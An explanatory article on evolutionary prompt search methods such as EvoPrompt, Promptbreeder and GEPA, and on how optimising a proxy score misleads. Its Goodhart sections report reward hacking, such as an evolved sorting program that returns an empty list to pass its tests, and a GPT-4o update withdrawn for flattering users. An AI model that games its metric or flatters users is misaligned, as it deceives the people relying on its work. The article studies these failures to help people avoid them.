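# Evolutionary prompt optimisation with language models, and the risks of optimising against a proxy metric

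## What is a prompt search, and how can its score mislead?

A prompt search is an automated way to improve the prompt, the written instructions given to a language model. A program tries many versions, scores each one on a set of examples and keeps the one that scores best. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change.

Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, define a prompt as an input that guides the output of a generative model. Most prompts combine a fixed part with a part that varies. For example, the instruction "Classify the tweet as positive or negative" stays the same while the tweet after it changes. They call this reusable frame a prompt template. In chat products, the fixed part is often a system prompt, a standing message from the developer that comes before anything the user writes. An edit to the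 system prompt applies to every later conversation. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, warns that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of future answers.

### The parts of a search

Schulhoff and colleagues describe writing prompts by hand as a cycle of running the model on a dataset, evaluating its outputs and modifying the template. A prompt search automates all three steps. The task model does the task, and the optimiser model writes new versions of the prompt, called candidates. A metric gives each output a numerical score. A rollout is one run of the task model on one example, including its output and score.

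One model can fill several of these roles. In *Post-training an LLM for RAG?* (2025), a paper on training models to answer from retrieved documents, a single model filled them all. It started from a human-written system message, answered a small set of training questions, graded its own answers from 1 to 5 against reference answers, criticised them and proposed new system messages. The lowest-scoring messages dropped out and the cycle repeated. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o did the tasks and rewrote the prompts, while the stronger GPT-5 evaluated outputs on the more complex tasks but wrote no prompts.

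When a task has one right answer, the metric can be a simple comparison of the output with the answer key. Tasks such as writing a summary or replying to a complaint have no single correct wording, so the usual metric is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs, generally against a rubric (a written list of criteria). *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) holds that nothing else scales for grading meaning, but argues that a judge's verdict should never settle the matter alone. One problem, Wahi observes, is that the verdict depends on how the judge interprets the rubric as well as on what the rubric contains.

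A search also needs examples to revise the prompt, choose between revisions and measure the final result. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) follows the usual arrangement, splitting each collection of 100, 200 or 300 examples in half. The task model worked through one half, and the optimiser model received the current prompt and the examples the task model got wrong. Accuracy on the other half, the selection set, determined which revision was kept. After at most three rounds, a separate test set, the held-out set, supplied the final figure. Many papers call the selection set the "validation set" or "development set".

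The separation matters because using an example for one purpose can bias the score when it is reused for the next. If the optimiser model has seen an example, it may have written the answer into the prompt. If an example helped to select the winning prompt, that prompt won partly because it happened to suit the example. Researchers do not always keep these uses separate. In the exploratory runs for *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) showed the optimiser model failures from the selection set. Enlarging that set therefore improved both the measurement and the information the optimiser model received, which they gave as a reason for running a second, pre-registered study.

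### Why evolution suits text

According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), evolution occurs wherever replication, variation and selection come together, even without living matter. An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that combines all three.

An evolutionary algorithm begins with a population of prompts for the same task, perhaps ten. A fitness function scores each prompt by averaging the metric over the selection set. Selection then picks parents, with better odds for higher scores; in one common scheme, a prompt with twice the score is twice as likely to be picked. Crossover combines two parents into a child, perhaps by joining the opening of one prompt to the formatting rules of the other. Mutation then alters the child, for example by rewording a sentence or adding a warning. The algorithm scores the children and discards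 the lowest-scoring prompts, old or new, to form the next generation. After a set number of generations, it returns the prompt with the highest score.

This procedure does not require a gradient. Training a neural network does, because it works by calculating, for every weight, which small change would reduce the error. Words cannot be adjusted by small amounts, so there is no point halfway between "list" and "summarise". Researchers with access to a model's parameters can get around this with "soft" prompts, strings of numbers that need not correspond to words, but these are hard for people to interpret. Developers of commercial models such as GPT-4 keep the parameters private and offer an interface that takes in text and returns text. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) formalises the problem for this situation. The searcher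 has no access to weights, internal activations or gradients, and wants the prompt with the lowest expected loss over all the inputs the task could present. Since nobody can test every input, the searcher uses a finite set of examples instead.

Evolutionary algorithms fit these conditions well, and Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Computation in the Era of Large Language Model*, recommend them for models with private parameters for that reason. Classical mutation and crossover change the elements of a solution independently, which works for lists of numbers but makes sentences incoherent. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, instead had a language model perform mutation and crossover, so that the new prompts still read as coherent instructions.

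### Goodhart's law

An evolutionary algorithm raises whatever its fitness function measures, which may not be what its user wants. Lehman and colleagues collected dozens of cases from researchers who had encountered this problem. One concerns GenProg, an algorithm that repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, with the number of tests passed as the fitness score. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that passed by returning an empty list every time, since an empty list contains nothing out of order.

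The general principle is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A later version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the principle with exams. Marks track knowledge reasonably well until the incentive to score highly is strong enough that some students cheat.

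*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a metric can diverge from a goal. In the regressional variant, choosing whatever scores highest also selects for error in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. In the extremal variant, selection moves things into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In the causal variant, someone acts on the metric, or on something connected with it, in a way that breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher changes students' grades without teaching them anything. In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals causes the divergence, as in the story, possibly a legend, that colonial authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras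 and people began farming cobras to collect it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal variant with a scorer that has learned a correlation between long answers and good ones, although both result from the answer being informative. Selecting for length then yields longer answers of the same quality. In a prompt search, an instruction to "answer in detail" could similarly raise an LLM judge's score without improving the answers.

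Goodhart's law does not always cause harm, and how much it causes depends on the errors in the metric. Karwowski and colleagues ran reinforcement learning in many small simulated environments with imperfect reward functions. In 19.3 per cent of their experiments, true performance rose and then fell as optimisation continued. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a mathematical reason for such variation. It models the metric as the goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, only a very weak form of the law appears. If very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal (a thicker "tail"), metric and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and pushing the metric higher tends to reduce the true goal.

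### Two errors in one score

A prompt search can go wrong in both of the ways described so far: the winner may have been lucky in its examples, or the metric may reward the wrong thing. It helps to write them separately. For a prompt $p$, let $S_n(p)$ be its score on the $n$ examples of the selection set, $M(p)$ the score it would get on average under the same metric over all the inputs the task could present, and $J(p)$ its true expected quality on the same scale. Then

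$$S_n(p) - J(p) = [S_n(p) - M(p)] + [M(p) - J(p)].$$

The first bracket is inflation and the second is the proxy gap. In practice nobody observes $M(p)$, and the score on the held-out set serves as an estimate of it. (Some authors reverse the sign of the proxy gap, among them Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, who subtract the proxy from the true reward.)

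Suppose a shop wants a model to answer customers' emails, and an LLM judge marks each reply as acceptable or not. The figures below are invented.

| | Starting prompt | Winning prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection set, $S_n$ | 0.72 | 0.90 | +0.18 |
| Expected score under the judge, $M$ | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| True expected quality, $J$ | 0.66 | 0.65 | −0.01 |

The winner's score exceeds its true quality by 0.25, of which 0.10 is inflation and 0.15 is the proxy gap. The search reports a gain of 18 points. On fresh emails graded by the same judge, the gain would be 10 points, so the search overstates it by 8. Yet customers get slightly worse replies than before.

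Choosing the prompt with the highest score on the selection set inflates that score. A prompt fixed in advance, without looking at the selection set, is as likely to be unlucky on it as lucky, so its inflation averages zero. On a selection set of twenty emails, a prompt whose expected score is 0.80 will by chance get eighteen or more right, a score of at least 0.90, about one time in five. With ten unrelated prompts of that quality, the chance that at least one reaches 0.90 is about nine in ten, and the search keeps the highest scorer. Real candidates are rewrites of one another, so ten of them amount to fewer than ten independent attempts. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) makes the same qualification about its own calculation of this effect. In that calculation, selection noise grows with the number of attempts and shrinks only with the square root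 of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

Using more selection examples does reduce the inflation in scores, though. Hu and Tang let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and compared the final score on the selection set with accuracy on 600 held-out items. The selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy with 16 selection examples, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256.

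The proxy gap does not depend on $n$. If the judge scores long, apologetic replies above correct ones, it will do so on a million emails just as it does on twenty. The sorting program that returned an empty list is the extreme case. It would have passed any number of further tests of the same kind, so its inflation was zero and its entire perfect score was proxy gap. Raising a score by exploiting a fault in the metric is called reward hacking.

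A proxy gap can also be harmless. Wahi gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every output. This leaves the ranking unchanged, so a search picks the same winner as it would with a perfect scorer. Errors do harm when they differ between candidates. Rearranging the equation shows that the score a search maximises is true quality plus proxy gap plus inflation. A point from any of the three counts the same, so the search will favour whichever is easiest to find.

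Machine learning has older names for much the same distinction. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert contrasts overfitting with over-optimisation. In overfitting, the training score improves while the held-out score gets worse, although both measure the same task. In over-optimisation, the score improves on held-out data too, but it becomes a worse measure of what users want. His example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model would endorse almost anything a user wrote. The update had done well on offline benchmarks, and testers had preferred it in side-by-side trials, but no evaluation before release measured flattery. The update changed the model's weights rather than a prompt, but a larger sample of the same benchmarks would still have missed this kind of fault.

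Goodhart's law does not fit neatly into this division. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* counts overfitting as an instance of the law, and Hu and Tang apply the regressional label to a search that keeps accepting lucky candidates. But regressional error can also be part of the proxy gap. If a judge happens to like one candidate's phrasing for no good reason, choosing the top score also selects for that error, and adding more examples will not remove it. Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional error as unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest variant to beat, since Bayesian statistics can discount a high score by its expected error. The two positions are compatible, but the discount requires some idea of how large the error is.

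Inflation is easy to estimate by scoring the winning prompt on examples that played no part in the search. Estimating the proxy gap requires a second measure of quality that does not share the metric's faults, such as expert review or tests that somebody else wrote, though this measure has faults of its own. Wahi calls true reward an idealisation and asks studies to state what their independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as an oracle.

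## How does a language model carry out mutation and crossover?

Random changes to the words of a prompt seldom leave it usable. For example, deleting "if" from "Answer yes only if the customer wants a refund" breaks the sentence, while deleting "only" keeps it grammatical but changes the rule. Two search methods from 2022 dealt with this by restricting the edits or rewriting whole sentences. The evolutionary methods of 2023 used a language model for mutation, and one of them, EvoPrompt, also used it for crossover.

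### Edits and rewrites without crossover

*GrIPS* (Prasad, Hase and colleagues, 2022) edits phrases instead of single words. A parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, first splits the instruction into phrases. GrIPS can then delete a phrase, swap two phrases, replace one with a paraphrase or put back a phrase it deleted earlier. In each round it makes five copies of the current instruction, applies one random edit to each and scores them on 100 labelled examples. The best copy replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. The search stops after ten rounds, or sooner if two rounds pass without improvement.

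On eight two-way classification tasks, GrIPS raised average accuracy by 9.36 points for GPT-2 XL, but by only 2.36 points for InstructGPT curie, the largest model tested. Even after this gain, GPT-2 XL's accuracy was 58.9 per cent, below the 59.8 per cent that a program would have scored by always giving the most common label. Prasad and colleagues also found that some edited instructions raised accuracy even though they no longer made sense to a human reader.

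Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *GPS* (Genetic Prompt Search), used models instead of edit rules to rewrite prompts. They tried translating a prompt into another language and back, blanking out words for a model to fill in, and asking a model for a second sentence with the same meaning. Each generation kept the prompts that scored best on 32 labelled examples and rewrote those. There was no crossover, so every child had a single parent. With T0 as the task model, average accuracy over ten tasks rose from 57.5 to 60.1 per cent, compared with 58.7 for GrIPS. In a comparison of the three rewriting methods, asking an 11-billion-parameter model for a sentence with the same meaning gave 61.7 per cent, while filling in blanks gave 57.7, hardly better than the original prompts.

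A language model can also write instructions from scratch. As *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) describes it, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) gives a model some inputs with their correct outputs and asks for an instruction that would connect them. A second, fixed prompt then asks for variations on the results. APE's developers found that quality levelled off after about three rounds, and they stopped repeating the process. Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO) also uses one elaborate fixed prompt to request every new version, and it scores the versions on a small fixed set of problems. It produced the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2 per cent on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Neither method runs a full evolutionary algorithm. *Promptbreeder* links APE's plateau to a loss of diversity among its prompts,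 which maintaining a varied population is meant to prevent.

### EvoPrompt's genetic algorithm

Guo and colleagues built two versions of EvoPrompt, one based on the genetic algorithm and one on differential evolution. Both use GPT-3.5 as the optimiser model.

The genetic form starts with ten prompts, some written by people and some generated by a model. To make a child, the program picks two parents at random, with probability proportional to their scores on the selection set. It sends both to GPT-3.5 with instructions to cross them and then mutate the result, and one worked example.

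Suppose a shop wants to sort its emails, and the two parent prompts are "Decide whether this email is a complaint or an enquiry" and "You handle post for a shop. Label each message complaint or enquiry." Crossover might give "You handle post for a shop. Decide whether this message is a complaint or an enquiry." Mutation might then change "Decide" to "Judge from the customer's tone".

Each round produces ten children, and the ten highest scorers among the twenty prompts survive. A run lasts ten rounds.

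How the program picks parents seems to matter little. Guo and colleagues tested two methods on two datasets, and the average score was 48.2 when higher-scoring prompts were more likely to be picked and 47.5 when parents were picked at random. One likely reason is that the survival step has already removed the weak prompts, so even a random draw picks from the best ten so far.

### Differential evolution on text

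Differential evolution was designed for lists of numbers. For each solution $x$ in the population, the algorithm picks three others, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and computes

$$y = a + F(b - c),$$

where $F$ is a fixed scaling factor. It then builds a trial solution by taking some numbers from $x$ and the rest from $y$. If the trial scores better than $x$, it takes $x$'s place. A common variant always uses the best solution so far as $a$.

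EvoPrompt has the optimiser model imitate each of these operations in words. The table shows one step for the shop's emails, again with invented prompts.

| Operation | Text |
|---|---|
| Draw two prompts at random ($b$ and $c$) | "Read the whole email, then label it complaint or enquiry." / "Look at the subject line, then label it complaint or enquiry." |
| Find where they differ | "Read the whole email" / "Look at the subject line" |
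| Mutate only those parts | "Read to the last line" / "Note what the customer asks for" |
| Put a mutated part into the best prompt ($a$) | Best prompt: "Look for signs of anger, then answer complaint or enquiry." Result: "Note what the customer asks for, then answer complaint or enquiry." |
| Cross the result with the current prompt ($x$) | Current prompt: "You work for a shop. Label this email complaint or enquiry. Reply with one word." Child: "You work for a shop. Note what the customer asks for, then answer complaint or enquiry. Reply with one word." |

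The program scores the child and the current prompt on the selection set and keeps the better of the two. It then moves on to the next prompt in the population.

The words "then label it complaint or enquiry" appear in both random prompts, so the model keeps them unchanged. Guo and colleagues reason that wording shared by two surviving prompts probably helps and should stay. Unlike in the genetic form, a child can replace only the prompt it came from, so ten versions of one good prompt cannot replace all the others in a single round. In Guo and colleagues' runs, differential evolution produced longer prompts that varied more in length.

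The analogy with the numerical method is loose, because the difference between two phrases has no direction or distance, unlike the difference between two lists of numbers. How far the phrases change depends on the model. Even so, the individual steps helped on at least one task, which was sorting sentences into subjective and objective. Alpaca-7b, a small open model, reached 75.6 per cent accuracy with the full procedure. Accuracy fell to 69.9 per cent when GPT-3.5 could mutate any part of the two prompts, and to 69.8 per cent when a random prompt replaced the best one. On a text simplification task, the same changes lowered the score by less than half a point.

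Across seven classification datasets, Alpaca-7b averaged 71.1 per cent accuracy with hand-written instructions, 73.8 with APE, 76.3 with the genetic form of EvoPrompt and 77.1 with the differential evolution form. Much of the improvement came from the subjectivity task, where the hand-written instruction scored 49.8, about the same as guessing between two labels. Guo and colleagues also optimised prompts for GPT-3.5 on 22 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning problems. Compared with the standard prompt "Let's think step by step", accuracy rose by an average of 2.5 points with the genetic form and 3.5 with differential evolution. These gains are less reliable because they come from a single run and the 50 examples used to select prompts for each task came from the test set.

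Writing the prompts accounts for a tiny share of the model calls. With ten prompts, ten rounds and 200 selection examples, a run makes 20,100 calls, of which 100 write new prompts and 20,000 test them.

Using a language model for mutation keeps prompts grammatical, but they can still describe the task badly. In the TREC dataset, the task is to sort questions into six types, such as questions about a person or a place. The best evolved prompt told the model to answer the questions in a way that non-native English speakers could understand, and it muddled the list of categories. It still scored 68.0 per cent, compared with 50.6 for the clear hand-written instruction, and the search selects prompts only by their score.

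### Evolving the instructions for mutation

EvoPrompt's instructions for crossover and mutation stay the same throughout a run. Promptbreeder, from Google DeepMind, evolves both its task prompts, which are the task model's instructions for answering questions, and its mutation prompts, which are the optimiser model's instructions for rewriting task prompts. One mutation prompt reads, in part, "Say that instruction again in another way."

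Each member of the population, called a unit, contains two task prompts and one mutation prompt. The model first responds to a question under one task prompt, then uses the other to turn that response into a final answer. To create the first units, the program combines a short description of the task with a random mutation prompt and a random "thinking style", such as "Let's think step by step". The model's continuation of this text becomes a task prompt.

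The population has 50 units. In each generation, the program pairs them at random and compares their scores on 100 questions drawn from the training set. It keeps the winner of each pair and replaces the loser with a mutated copy of the winner, so half the population changes each generation. Luck can decide a single comparison, but the questions change from batch to batch, so no single batch determines the result of the whole run, which typically lasts 20 to 30 generations.

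For every mutation, the program picks one of nine operators at random. They fall into five classes.

| Class | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mutation | The task description alone, or a mutation prompt and a task prompt | A new task prompt |
| Estimation of distribution | A list of task prompts from the population, or of past winners | Another task prompt to continue the list |
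| Hypermutation | A mutation prompt to improve, or the task description and a thinking style | A new mutation prompt |
| Lamarckian mutation | Working that led to a correct answer | A guess at the instruction behind it |
| Crossover and shuffling | Nothing, since the program does this itself | Nothing |

Crossover in Promptbreeder is much cruder than in EvoPrompt. After a mutation, the program has a one-in-ten chance of replacing a task prompt with a complete one from another unit, without using a model to blend the two. In runs where units also store worked examples to show the task model, shuffling changes which examples a unit stores.

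The list-based operators needed some trial and error. Fernando and colleagues left the scores off one list because the model did not seem to understand them and copied entries instead. Another operator lists prompts from worst to best but labels them as running from best to worst, because with an accurate heading the model stuck too closely to the last prompt.

Hypermutation is how the mutation prompts themselves change. Let $P$ be a task prompt, $M$ its mutation prompt and $H$ the fixed instruction "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". Writing $+$ for joining two texts, the model produces

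$$M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M), \qquad P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M' + P).$$

The language model immediately uses the new mutation prompt $M'$ to produce a new task prompt $P'$, which the unit then uses to compete. Mutation prompts are not scored in the tournament themselves, but they spread if the task prompts in their unit win. The top level, $H$, is still a sentence that a person wrote.

With Google's PaLM 2-L, Promptbreeder scored 83.9 per cent on GSM8K without worked examples, ahead of OPRO at 80.2 and APE at 77.9. Its best prompt was essentially the single word "SOLUTION". On ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset, it evolved a pair of long prompts that scored 89 per cent, compared with 80 for a one-line instruction. On AddSub, a set of simple arithmetic problems, it scored 87.8, below the 92.2 that a hand-written strategy had reached with an older OpenAI model.

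When Fernando and colleagues removed the self-referential operators one at a time, accuracy fell in nearly every case. The most valuable operator was the one that rewrites the task description when the population is first created. This happens before any mutation prompt has evolved, so the experiment is stronger evidence for starting with a varied population than for evolving mutation prompts.

The EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder figures all date from 2023. Newer models have since replaced Alpaca-7b, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2-L, so the size of these gains is a poor guide to how much a prompt search would improve results today.

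### Short prompts as a second objective

Long prompts cost more to run, but a search that scores only accuracy doesn't favour short ones. *MOPrompt* (Câmara, Luz and colleagues, 2025) minimises both the error rate and the number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). GPT-4o mini performs crossover and mutation much as in EvoPrompt, but the method differs in how it selects which prompts survive.

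One prompt dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. A prompt with 90 per cent accuracy and 12 tokens dominates one with 88 per cent and 15 tokens, but not one with 93 per cent and 20. The prompts that nothing dominates form the Pareto front. An established algorithm, NSGA-II, fills the next generation from this front first, then from the prompts that only the front dominates, and so on. When it has to choose within a group, it prefers prompts with few close neighbours, which keeps a range of compromises available. The user picks one at the end. (GEPA, another evolutionary search, builds its front from scores on individual examples and has its optimiser model read full traces of the task model's runs.)

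Câmara and colleagues tested the method on Portuguese film reviews, with ten prompts and ten generations. For Sabiazinho-3, a model trained for Brazilian Portuguese, it found an 11-token instruction with 97 per cent accuracy. Their version of EvoPrompt reached the same accuracy with 16 tokens. With Google's Gemma-2B, the shorter prompts were one or two percentage points less accurate than EvoPrompt's. The second objective did not improve accuracy in any of the four comparisons.

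The evidence is also thin because the reported accuracy was measured on the same 100 reviews that guided the search, and a one-point difference is a single review. The saving is also small in practice, since every request includes a film review, which is usually far longer than either instruction.

### Comparisons in place of labels

The searches described so far score prompts against known answers. Many tasks have no known answers, and for these an LLM judge can compare the outputs of two prompts and pick the better one. Turning a series of these verdicts into a fitness score is difficult.

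Nair, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Tournament of Prompts*, borrowed the Elo rating from chess. Their system, DEEVO, pairs prompts at random and runs both on the same input. A language model then debates the two outputs for three rounds and names a winner. Every prompt starts with a rating of 1000. If prompt $i$ has rating $r_i$ and its opponent has $r_j$, its expected result and new rating are

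$$e_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}, \qquad r_i' = r_i + K(s_i - e_i),$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how fast ratings move. With $K = 32$, a prompt rated 1200 gains about 8 points for beating one rated 1000 and drops about 24 for losing to it.

The debate also guides crossover. The optimiser model reads the transcript and combines the strengths it identifies into a child prompt, drawing more on the winning prompt. 40% of the time, a further request mutates the child by adding, changing, removing or reordering instructions. Some places in the next generation are reserved for new prompts, which have had no chance to build up a rating.

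DEEVO reached 83.7 per cent accuracy on a dataset of customer-service conversations, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten starting prompts and five generations. Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization (SPO), an earlier method that also works without labels, reached 77.3 per cent. The two methods performed equally well on a navigation task from BBH. Replacing DEEVO's debate with a single verdict from a judge lowered its customer-service accuracy to 74.1 per cent, so the debate appears to account for most of the advantage.

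The ratings are weak evidence of quality. Nair and colleagues report correlations of only 0.137 and 0.156 between Elo and accuracy. Such low correlations are unsurprising because a prompt plays one match per generation, on one input, so its rating is based on at most five matches. The rise in average Elo over the generations, which they also present as a sign of improvement, would occur even if no prompt got better, because the system keeps discarding low-rated prompts and new prompts enter at 1000.

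The Prompt Duel Optimizer collects more verdicts and chooses more carefully which pairs of prompts to compare. Fifty prompts make 1,225 possible pairs, too many for a judge to compare on a large set of inputs. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of pairs as a "dueling bandit" problem, in which a program must find the best of several options from a limited number of head-to-head comparisons.

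For each pair of prompts, the program counts wins and losses and converts them into a probability distribution, $\mathrm{Beta}(\text{wins}+1, \text{losses}+1)$, over the chance that one prompt beats the other. To choose the next duel, it draws random values from these distributions and selects the prompt that beats the most rivals in the draw. It then draws again to choose an opponent, picking the prompt with the highest drawn chance of beating the first, among those the first has not clearly beaten. If one prompt has won three of four duels against another, about one draw in five will still put its chance of winning below one half, so the pair may well meet again. After 30 wins in 40 duels, fewer than one draw in a thousand will do so, and the program uses its remaining duels on other pairs.

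Periodically, the optimiser model writes variations of the current leading prompt. The program adds them to the pool and can drop the weakest prompts to make room. The search returns the prompt that beats the most rivals, where beating a rival means winning more than half of the comparisons against it.

With Llama 3.3 70B in every role, this search had the highest accuracy on 13 of 16 BBH tasks among methods that used no labels. On a logic puzzle called Web of Lies, it scored 94.2 per cent, compared with 86.1 for the next best method. Wu and colleagues also ran the search without mutation, using only the original 20 prompts. Adding mutation gave a statistically significant improvement on eight of the 16 tasks and made none worse. On a geometry task, the method scored 59.8 per cent, below SPO's 65.0. When two prompts gave different answers on that task, the judge picked the correct one only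 59 per cent of the time.

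## How does GEPA use written feedback and a Pareto front?

Most of the searches described so far reduce each answer to a score before the optimiser model writes anything. EvoPrompt, for example, gives its optimiser model two prompts to blend, but not the questions that the task model got wrong with each. A reply to a customer may score 0 because the task model looked up the wrong order, overlooked a question or wrote in the wrong language, and each fault needs a different change to the prompt.

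Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *GEPA* that a language model can learn more from reading the record of a failed attempt than from its score. Their method, GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), gives the optimiser model these records and written comments on what went wrong. It uses a Pareto front to decide which prompt to rewrite next. They released the paper in July 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

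GEPA can optimise a system that has several prompts. The shop's email system might have one component that searches the order records and another that writes the reply, each with its own prompt. A candidate is then the complete set of prompts.

### One round of the search

GEPA needs a training set, a separate selection set and a starting candidate, whose prompts can be as short as one line. It scores the starting candidate on every selection example and places it in a pool. Each round then goes as follows:

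1. GEPA picks a parent from the pool, using the Pareto front.
2. It picks one of the parent's components, taking them in turn.
3. It runs the parent on three training examples and records a trace of each run, including the component's inputs, outputs and reasoning.
4. The optimiser model reads the component's current prompt, the traces and the feedback, then writes a new prompt for that component.
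5. GEPA runs the new candidate on the same three examples and discards it unless its average score is higher than the parent's.
6. If the new candidate passes, GEPA scores it on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection set.

The user sets the budget as a number of metric calls, each of which scores one rollout. With 300 selection examples, a rejected rewrite uses six calls and an accepted one uses 306. A budget of 7,000 calls therefore covers scoring the starting candidate and at most 21 accepted rewrites. GEPA calls the optimiser model far less often, between 17 and 92 times per run in the experiments. Agrawal and colleagues note that selection scores take up most of the budget and suggest using fewer selection examples, though scores from a smaller set would depend more on chance.

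DSPy, a framework for building programs out of calls to language models, includes GEPA and offers three preset budgets. For a program with two components and 100 examples, DSPy's *GEPA in depth* lists these budgets as about 1,330, 1,740 and 2,045 metric calls. The guide recommends a cheap task model, which runs constantly, and a stronger optimiser model, which runs once per rewrite.

The test on three examples is a weak filter. If the metric marks answers right or wrong, and the parent and rewrite each have a 50% chance of answering each example correctly, the rewrite will still score higher about one time in three. GEPA relies on the full selection set to identify these cases, and the small test mainly avoids making 300 calls for every bad rewrite.

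### What the optimiser model reads

Many metrics produce useful text while computing a score. For example, a program that tests code collects error messages before it reports how many tests passed. Agrawal and colleagues have the metric return this text along with the score. For document retrieval, the feedback lists the relevant documents that the system has not yet retrieved. For tasks that constrain the form of an answer, it lists which constraints the answer met and which it broke.

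Suppose a customer asks about two missing items and the shop's system replies about one. The trace shows that the first component searched the order records for only one item, and the written feedback is that the reply ignored the other. The optimiser model can then add "Search for every item the customer mentions" to the search prompt. With only a score of 0.5, it would have had to guess which component was at fault. If a metric returns only a number, DSPy passes on a generic sentence stating the score, and its documentation describes the result as a much weaker version of GEPA.

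A fixed prompt tells the optimiser model to turn this material into a new prompt containing a detailed description of the task, any general strategy that worked, and all "niche and domain specific factual information", because the task model may not have access to that information later. The rewritten prompts are therefore long. In one question-answering system, the component that writes the second search query originally had a one-line prompt that named its inputs and output. GEPA's version says that the first search usually covers only one part of the question, and that the second should look for connected topics instead of rephrasing the question. It includes an example in which the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the second should look for the region.

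Much of the improvement can come from the first rewrite. In a run on PUPA, a task about protecting private information, the starting prompt scored 82.26. The first rewrite on the path to the winning prompt scored 90.99, and the next two scored 94.44 and 94.67.

The optimiser model reads training examples in full, along with feedback that may reveal the answers, and it appears to copy details into the prompt. One late PUPA prompt instructs the task model to remove names from users' requests and includes a person's full name as an example. That name appears to have come from a training example and is visible to anyone who can read the prompt.

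The three-example test cannot catch copied answers, because it uses the examples that the optimiser model has just read. The selection set can catch them, because the optimiser model never sees it and the answers to three training emails help little with 300 others. The winner's selection score can still be inflated, though.

The protection against copied answers disappears if the user does not supply a selection set. DSPy then reuses the training set, as does the GEPA library, according to its *optimize* reference page. A prompt full of copied answers would score well on that set, and the scores would not favour a prompt with general rules.

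Reusing the examples makes sense when they are the problems the user wants solved. Agrawal and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on kernels, small programs written for a particular chip. They measured how much of an AMD chip's capacity for parallel arithmetic each kernel used. The average was 4.25 per cent when the model could correct its code up to ten times, and 30.52 per cent with GEPA. A single GEPA prompt for all the kernels reached 26.85 per cent. They describe these results as early, and since GEPA optimised its prompts on the same kernels, the figures don't show how well it would do on new ones.

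### Choosing parents from the Pareto front

The search can get stuck if it always picks the candidate with the best average score as the parent. In one run that used this rule, the first rewrite improved on the starting prompt, and the search then used the rest of its budget trying to improve that rewrite, without success.

GEPA instead looks for candidates that do best on particular examples. It treats each selection example as a separate objective, whereas the objectives in MOPrompt's Pareto front, described earlier, were accuracy and length. The table shows invented scores for four prompts on four emails, with the best score for each email in bold.

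| Prompt | Refund request | Late parcel | Email in Spanish | Two questions | Average | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | **0.8** | 0.3 | **0.6** | 0.650 | 60% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | **0.9** | 0.4 | 0.550 | 20% |
| C | **0.9** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0% |
| D | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | **0.6** | 0.625 | 20% |

GEPA first lists every prompt that has or ties for the best score on at least one email. All four qualify. It then removes any prompt that another one dominates. Prompt A does at least as well as C on every email and better on two, so GEPA removes C and keeps A, B and D.

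Next, GEPA counts the emails on which each remaining prompt has the best score. A has three, B has one and D has one, making five in total. A therefore has a three-in-five chance of becoming the next parent, while B and D each have a one-in-five chance.

GEPA keeps prompt B in contention, despite its having the lowest average of the four, because it contains something that works on Spanish emails. It rules out C, which has a higher average than B, because A scores at least as well as C in every column. If GEPA rewrote only the prompt with the best average, it would always start from A, and the optimiser model would have to rediscover how to handle Spanish. A prompt that matched the best score in every column would average 0.80, compared with 0.65 for A. Such a prompt may not exist, but keeping B gives the search a second place to start looking for it.

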